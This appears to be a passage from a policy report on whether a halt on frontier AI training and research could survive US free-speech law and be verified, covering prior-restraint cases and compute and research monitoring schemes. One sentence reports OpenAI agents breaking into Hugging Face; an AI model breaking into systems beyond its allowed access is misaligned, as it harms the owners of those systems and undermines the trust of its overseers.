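| Export controls on technical information | Unpublished knowledge and the people who receive it | No | No, published information and fundamental research are exempt |
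| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | No | Partly, for people who apply before publishing |
| Conditions on public funding | Money and the people who accept it | Partly, for publicly funded runs | Partly, for researchers who accept the conditions |

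## Free-speech limits on restricting publication in the United States

A ban on publishing training methods would restrict what people may say, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A training halt would restrict a computation that itself communicates nothing, although engineers wrote the code and people will read what the finished model produces. A government may therefore find it much easier to defend stopping a training run than blocking a paper that makes the run cheaper. But no court has considered either measure, and as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

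### Blocking speech before it occurs

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that blocks speech before it occurs. Examples include an injunction against a magazine article and a rule that a researcher must get an official's permission before posting a paper. If the law only punishes speech afterwards, the researcher can post the paper and argue in court that she committed no crime. People will have read it by then, so punishment is a poor way to suppress a particular paper, though the threat of punishment would deter many people from publishing.

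American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. People who need a licence to speak tend to censor themselves, and an official who refuses one can easily hide a bad reason for doing so. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Two justices wrote that the government must prove that disclosure would certainly cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lower courts have used their test since.

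Laws that do not act as prior restraints face easier tests. If a law restricts speech based on its content, courts apply "strict scrutiny", and the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the law applies regardless of content, courts apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires only a substantial relation to an important interest. In Mark and Scher's example, a law against showing cannabis in public service announcements depends on content, while a law against televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m. does not.

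### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the political magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together himself, without a leaked document, but the born-secret rule of the Atomic Energy Act applied regardless of how someone obtained the information.

The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He found that the government had met the requirements of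 the Act and the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

No higher court reviewed that finding, because the government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much the same information. The magazine ran its article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule, and Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

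The case shows that an American judge may block the publication of a scientific idea, but it is weak support for blocking AI papers. Congress had already defined nuclear secrets by statute, and everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government could now point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But that incident fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation, and nobody has traced it to a published paper.

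The injunction also failed in practice. It held back one magazine for less than eight months and could not stop other people from working out or sharing the same design.

### Export licences for mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, is a closer comparison. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish ideas that had both civilian and military uses, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreakers. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. Two years later an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of a conference at Cornell, warning that participants might face criminal penalties unless they obtained licences under the arms-export rules. The letter alarmed the researchers, although the agency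 had apparently not authorised it.

In 1978, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the licensing scheme for public cryptography under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) was unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, they called it a prior restraint on ideas that lacked meaningful safeguards. Their opinion did not bind the government, which kept the rules.

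The department later proposed a more useful distinction in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The government may require a licence from someone who arranges to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology, or who circulates technical data to promote a sale. But requiring one is presumptively unconstitutional when the person has no connection to a foreign enterprise and merely has reason to believe that foreigners might take the data abroad and make weapons with it. On this view, an American company might need a licence to teach a foreign laboratory how to train a frontier model, but a professor would not need one to post the same method online, even if she expected the laboratory to read it.

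In another opinion, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Office of Legal Counsel examined rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. It advised that the rules could cover far more conduct if they punished people after an export instead of requiring a licence beforehand. A licensing requirement would probably be upheld only if it were limited to exports likely to cause grave harm under the Pentagon Papers test. The office also thought the proposed rules could be challenged as vague. A law against papers that "materially advance" superintelligence, the phrase in MIRI's draft agreement, could face the same challenge.

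### Bernstein and the limits of "code is speech"

People often summarise the later court cases as having established that "code is speech". The courts decided rather less than that.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he explained in a paper and wrote as a program of less than four printed pages. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials classed the program as a munition and in 1993 told him the same about the paper. According to *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they cleared the paper only in June 1995, four months after he had sued. The court held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. By then the government had moved the controls to the Commerce Department,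 and in 1997 the same judge, Marilyn Patel, struck down that department's rules too.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the trial judge that cryptographers' source code is protected speech. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people as well as computers, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as mathematicians do in equations. In her view, source code keeps its protection even though it also performs a function.

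Fletcher held that the rules failed because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the safeguards the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether the last requirement always applies. The encryption rules did not allow a court to review a refusal. They set a 90-day limit for decisions, but an official could avoid it by referring the application to the President, who had no deadline.

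Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software surely expresses nothing, and she gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought people mostly use encryption code as a tool, but he accepted that the First Amendment might protect Bernstein's academic use of it.

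The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules for openly published encryption code, and the court sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it. She dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the relaxed rules were constitutional. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she found that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake. Bernstein writes on his website, cr.yp.to, that she dismissed the case as unripe, or premature. A commentator complained in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) that the government had escaped a ruling by easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

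A government could likewise require licences for AI papers, discourage publication for several years, and relax the rules before an appeal court ruled on them.

### Junger and later cases

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but might need one for an electronic copy. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

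The judges in *Junger* also held that a court should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it, but national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. *Junger* is a stronger precedent than *Bernstein* because the court never withdrew it, but it leaves governments more room to regulate code.

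Other courts have used that leeway to uphold limits on software. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that decrypts DVDs. Mark and Scher list later rulings for the government on software for simulating nuclear reactions and files for making hard-to-trace "ghost guns". The judges disagreed about whether software is speech, but in each case they thought the government's interest in controlling what the software did was strong enough to justify the restriction.

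These cases give a government more support for restricting a working program than for restricting a paper in plain English, because a paper cannot itself perform a task such as decrypting a DVD.

### Mark and Scher on AI

Mark and Scher apply these precedents to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them as text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine rather than information for a person. They add that text someone produces with a language model probably counts as that person's speech, although the model itself has no speech rights.

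They conclude that a system for classifying AI research would lead to a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. Requiring a licence to release a model would be an "administrative prior restraint", which courts allow with safeguards like those in *Freedman*. They expect administrative law to be the main difficulty for such a licence. Courts now require clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance, and agencies write rules more slowly than AI develops.

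Mark and Scher acknowledge that much of this is unsettled. Courts may give research inside companies less protection than academic research, and may decide that the First Amendment does not apply to AI models at all. Mark and Scher still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection. MIRI, which published the analysis as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), called it a starting point outside its team's expertise and said that Mark, a fellow at another organisation, had done most of the work.

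Their conclusion about research is more credible because it is inconvenient for Scher, whose draft treaty would restrict research. Their conclusion about weights is less secure because it depends on an analogy between weights and object code. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but Fletcher expressly left that question open.

The analogy has weaknesses, because interpretability researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a laboratory might release a small model so that others can check a finding. Such a release would resemble Bernstein's use of his program, which he wrote partly to demonstrate an idea and left too incomplete to encrypt anything.

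In the dispute over Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that free-speech protection should extend to language models themselves. Mark and Scher also cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who notes that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, which is why it can cover the words of foreign propagandists and even of the dead. Volokh was writing about model outputs, not weights or training, but a court that accepted his argument might ask whether a ban on releasing weights keeps people from text they have a right to receive. Peter Salib, another scholar they cite, argues that model outputs are not protected speech, which would remove this objection to a ban.

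### Four rules compared

The grades below assume that Congress passes each rule in a carefully drafted statute and that the government can explain the danger it wants to prevent. No court has ruled on any of the four.

| Rule | Legal risk | Main reason for the grade | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap on training | Low to moderate | It limits computation, whatever the model is for | Whether training a model is a form of expression |
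| Ban on releasing weights | Moderate | Courts have upheld limits on software because of what it does | Whether weights are speech |
| Mandatory review of papers | High | It is a licence requirement for scientific writing | Whether the danger from an AI paper can justify a prior restraint |
| Ban on conceptual research | Very high | It restricts ideas directly | Whether the government may forbid theoretical work that nobody has published |

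A FLOP cap resembles a building permit requirement. A city can use its permit rules to obstruct a newspaper that wants to build a printing plant, but the Supreme Court considers such rules too blunt to treat as censorship unless somebody misuses them. A cap is also blunt because it stops a large training run whether the model would write political essays or predict the weather.

However, a cap would apply only to AI, while a permit rule covers every building, so a developer could compare the cap to a limit on the size of printing presses. Even if a court accepted the comparison, it would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify.

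Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, a complete moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint, whereas a licence with clear standards would be safer. This seems too pessimistic for a numerical cap, because a developer subject to one could still publish any method, train smaller models and say anything with the models it already has.

Exemptions would make a limit on training runs harder to defend in court, because an official who could approve a large run for safety research and refuse one for another purpose would have some of the discretion that made the encryption rules fail in court. A fixed limit with no exceptions would be the easiest to defend, but it would also do the most damage to safety research.

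A ban on releasing weights would restrict something people can run, so the government could rely on *Junger* and *Corley*. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government restrict a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, but some judges may find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

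A ban on releasing model weights would be safest from a free-speech challenge if it covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests. A ban on releasing any weights would also stop a student from sharing a model too small to hurt anyone, and a court that considered weights to be speech would probably strike it down.

Mandatory review of papers is much riskier. If the researcher with the fourfold saving had to submit her paper to an agency before posting it, she would be in nearly the same position as Bernstein. Congress could correct the faults in the review scheme he faced by setting a short deadline for review, letting her go to court and requiring the agency to prove its case. Pierce proposed a statute for limited review of cryptography papers after a voluntary scheme had failed.

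Even with good procedures, the government would probably have to show that publishing the paper would cause direct and immediate harm. But a more efficient training method harms nobody until someone obtains the chips, trains a dangerous model, and misuses it or loses control of it. If a training halt were in force, the researcher's lawyers could also argue that the government could respond to her paper by lowering the cap, which would restrict less speech. To rebut this, the government would need evidence for MIRI's claim that it cannot keep lowering the cap without eventually monitoring home computers.

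Congress could instead make publication a crime, without requiring anyone to seek permission first. This would avoid the objections to licensing, but the law would still restrict papers based on their content, so courts would probably apply strict scrutiny. A treaty would not avoid that scrutiny, because the Constitution takes precedence over treaties.

A government restricting experiments can argue that it is regulating conduct, as it does when it limits work on dangerous viruses. That argument would be harder to make for a ban on conceptual research, because a written proof only expresses an idea. Fletcher had "no doubt" that courts would treat a licence requirement for publishing mathematical equations as a prior restraint. Her opinion no longer has legal force, but few judges seem likely to disagree with her on that point.

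The doctrine of prior restraint protects communication, so it is less useful to the theorist if she never shows her work to anyone. She would have to rely on academic freedom or on a broader claim that the government may not forbid thought. The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule is the nearest precedent for controlling an idea from its creation. According to Mark and Scher, *The Progressive* is the only case that has directly tested that rule against the First Amendment, and it concerned an article that a magazine was about to print, not private notes.

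## Whether governments could check compliance

A halt could survive every challenge in American courts and still collapse if neither the United States nor China could tell whether the other was complying. How well a government can check compliance depends on how much evidence a violation leaves, and a training run leaves much more evidence than an idea does.

A frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a large supply of electricity for months. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. Inspectors can visit those buildings, count the chips and read the power meters.

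Violations of a publication ban are easy to detect, because inspectors can find a published paper as readily as other readers can. But by then anyone can read it, and the inspectors may not learn who wrote it. A public release of model weights is just as visible. Checking that a company has deleted its weights is much harder, since developers save many copies during ordinary training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

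A small experiment may occupy a few chips for an afternoon, and a theorist working alone may leave nothing but notes.

### Checking large training runs

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work out how governments could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their working paper for the research institute RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

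In their scheme, companies declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared run happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. A government that wanted to cheat would try to evade whichever check was weakest. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of violations on the first three checks but only 40 per cent of hidden clusters, a government could hide a cluster and face only a 40 per cent risk of being caught.

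Baker and colleagues therefore want several separate methods for every check, and they describe six.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Some versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
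| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat random parts of the declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations with their usual methods | Already in use |

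If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Real methods are not fully independent, but they can reinforce one another. For example, someone who tampers with a chip's security features needs helpers, any of whom might reveal the tampering.

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but making them secure might mean replacing existing chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

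*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as already usable, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. This would be convincing, but nobody could use those chips to run existing models.

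*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could check many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. One of its schemes combines simple monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified centre that can analyse the results without exposing secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking compliance with export controls through video inspections of data centres and short-notice requests for customers to return particular chips. It argues that governments could use these checks to test methods before they need them for a wider agreement.

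The size of the cap also affects how easily inspectors can enforce it. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days at half their peak speed perform

2,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is nearly eight times MIRI's cap, but near the bottom of the range Baker and colleagues had in mind. A run just over MIRI's cap might fall within the margin of error of their sensors. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so a violation would be much easier to detect. MIRI's draft partly makes up for its cap being harder to check by requiring all but the smallest clusters to move into monitored buildings.

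Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could enforce any fixed limit indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to build defences. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production and perhaps "computationally expensive AI algorithmic experiments". Restricting only those experiments would be much narrower than the research restriction in Article VIII, and more practical because they are the ones inspectors are most likely to see.

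### Twenty-eight ways to check research

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) addresses the harder problem of checking compliance with research restrictions. It lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve are for monitoring organisations whose legitimate work is close to banned research, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous methods, data and models from spreading. Scher ranked the mechanisms informally and did not test them, and he acknowledges that five of the 28 do not count as verification in the usual sense.

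One of his preferred ways to find secret projects is to rely on whistleblowers. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

For known organisations, Scher prefers automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found banned research, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

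Pre-publication review in sensitive fields would catch honest mistakes, but not people who submit nothing.

The list also includes the draft treaty's check for unapproved methods in permitted training runs, which links the research restriction to the training halt. A secret group might discover something on a few chips, but it could not use the discovery on a large monitored cluster without revealing it. So even if inspectors cannot find the research, they may still be able to block its most dangerous use.

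### How many people inspectors would have to watch

The number of relevant researchers depends on how broadly the group is defined. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Counting attendance at the top conferences gives the figure of 70,000 mentioned earlier. The main chip companies employ about a million people, and probably millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

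Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 40 interviews every working day, which two large governments could manage. For 70,000 people, it would take 560 a day. A programme that tried to include everyone with basic knowledge of AI would amount to mass surveillance.

Scher estimates that making the research a crime would itself cut total effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a stronger effect, guessing that a ban would deter 99.9 per cent of people, although their figure is for people rather than effort.

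Even if research effort fell only to 10 per cent of its current level, progress could slow greatly. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a 3-fold annual gain in efficiency would shrink to 3^0.1, or about 1.12-fold. Ten years of research would then reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about as much as one year does now. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI agents might replace some of the missing people.

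Criminal law also deters individuals and companies much better than it deters governments, because a state that decided to break the treaty would not prosecute its own scientists for helping. A rival mainly needs to know whether such a state programme exists, and the estimate of 1 to 10 per cent is of little help in judging that.

### Article IX

Article IX of the draft treaty would require governments to use some of these methods. Each government would assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work comes close to restricted topics, so that they know the rules. The agency would also penalise violations and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries.

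The Technical Body would develop the international checks, and the article suggests three:

- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.
- Inspectors could monitor whether these people are employed.
- The United States and China could place auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

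Monitoring employment could help because frontier research depends on few people. If a government recruited a dozen leading researchers for a secret programme, somebody might notice that they had left their jobs. Scher and colleagues also see employment as an incentive to comply. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

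The auditors also have a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But an auditor at an AI company would have to decide whether a code change was routine maintenance or a better way to train general-purpose models, and Article VIII gives little guidance on this.

The rule on accidental discoveries could defeat its own purpose. The agency would share each report with the Technical Body, which Article X requires to pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments. An American company that accidentally discovered a much better training method would in effect have to give it to China. Companies and governments would therefore have a strong motive not to report the most important discoveries.

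Article X would also require a country to admit inspectors to suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council would first have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, although no member has ever demanded one.

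### Privacy, repression and leaks

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing, use secure computers that report little more than whether a company passed a test, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher warns that his mechanisms could leak secrets and that bad actors could use them for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive and says some others would need extremely careful design.

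Monitoring people endangers civil liberties more than monitoring machines does. Interviews, home searches and monitoring software on a scientist's computer can reveal her opinions, which a power meter in a data centre cannot. A government could also use these powers against critics who have nothing to do with superintelligence.

Scher suggests funding research to improve lie detectors, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could easily abuse the technology. Their caution seems right, since police forces could still use a reliable lie detector after the halt ended.

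Ordinary users would also lose some privacy. Scher proposes using software to screen everything people ask a capable model and everything it produces, to stop AI systems from doing banned research. AI companies already screen for some prohibited uses, but under a treaty they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening was complete.

### What could remain hidden

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100 GPUs, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project, but not necessarily a few researchers using ordinary hardware.

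A country with no secret AI programme must also convince its rivals that it has none, and it may be unwilling to open its military sites to do so. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles and launchers, and no comparable count would show that nobody is working on an algorithm.

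Automating AI research would make verification methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, less useful. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. A project that used AI agents for most of the research could employ far fewer people. Governments could introduce the methods that rely on people soonest, but these may lose much of their value before the technical methods are ready.

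### What inspectors learn from published research

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyses published scientific papers. Scher thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI. Some people who reject the restrictions might publish banned work openly.

Papers that could still be published legally would be at least as useful. Governments that relied on a compute cap would need to know how quickly better methods were weakening it, and current estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on published results. Barnett was able to estimate how much compute past discoveries had needed only because researchers had described their experiments. Inspectors could also use published papers to learn which methods are already known, which would help them recognise an unfamiliar one in a training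 run.

A publication ban would remove much of this evidence. A group that suddenly stops publishing may attract attention when researchers normally publish, but under a ban a secret programme would look much like a laboratory that is obeying the law.

Pre-publication review could replace some of the information inspectors lose, because inspectors would still see the papers researchers submit. Outside scientists would not see these papers, so they could not point out a danger the inspectors had missed. Most other countries would have to trust what the US government, the Chinese government and the Technical Body told them.

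MIRI could reply that a paper showing inspectors how far the required compute has fallen may also show everyone else how to reduce it. One compromise would be to keep methods secret but publish measurements, such as how much compute each model took to train and how well it performed. OpenAI has already released figures on its progress in pre-training. A company would have a reason to understate its progress if it wanted to avoid a lower cap, so inspectors would need access to the models and training records to check such figures.
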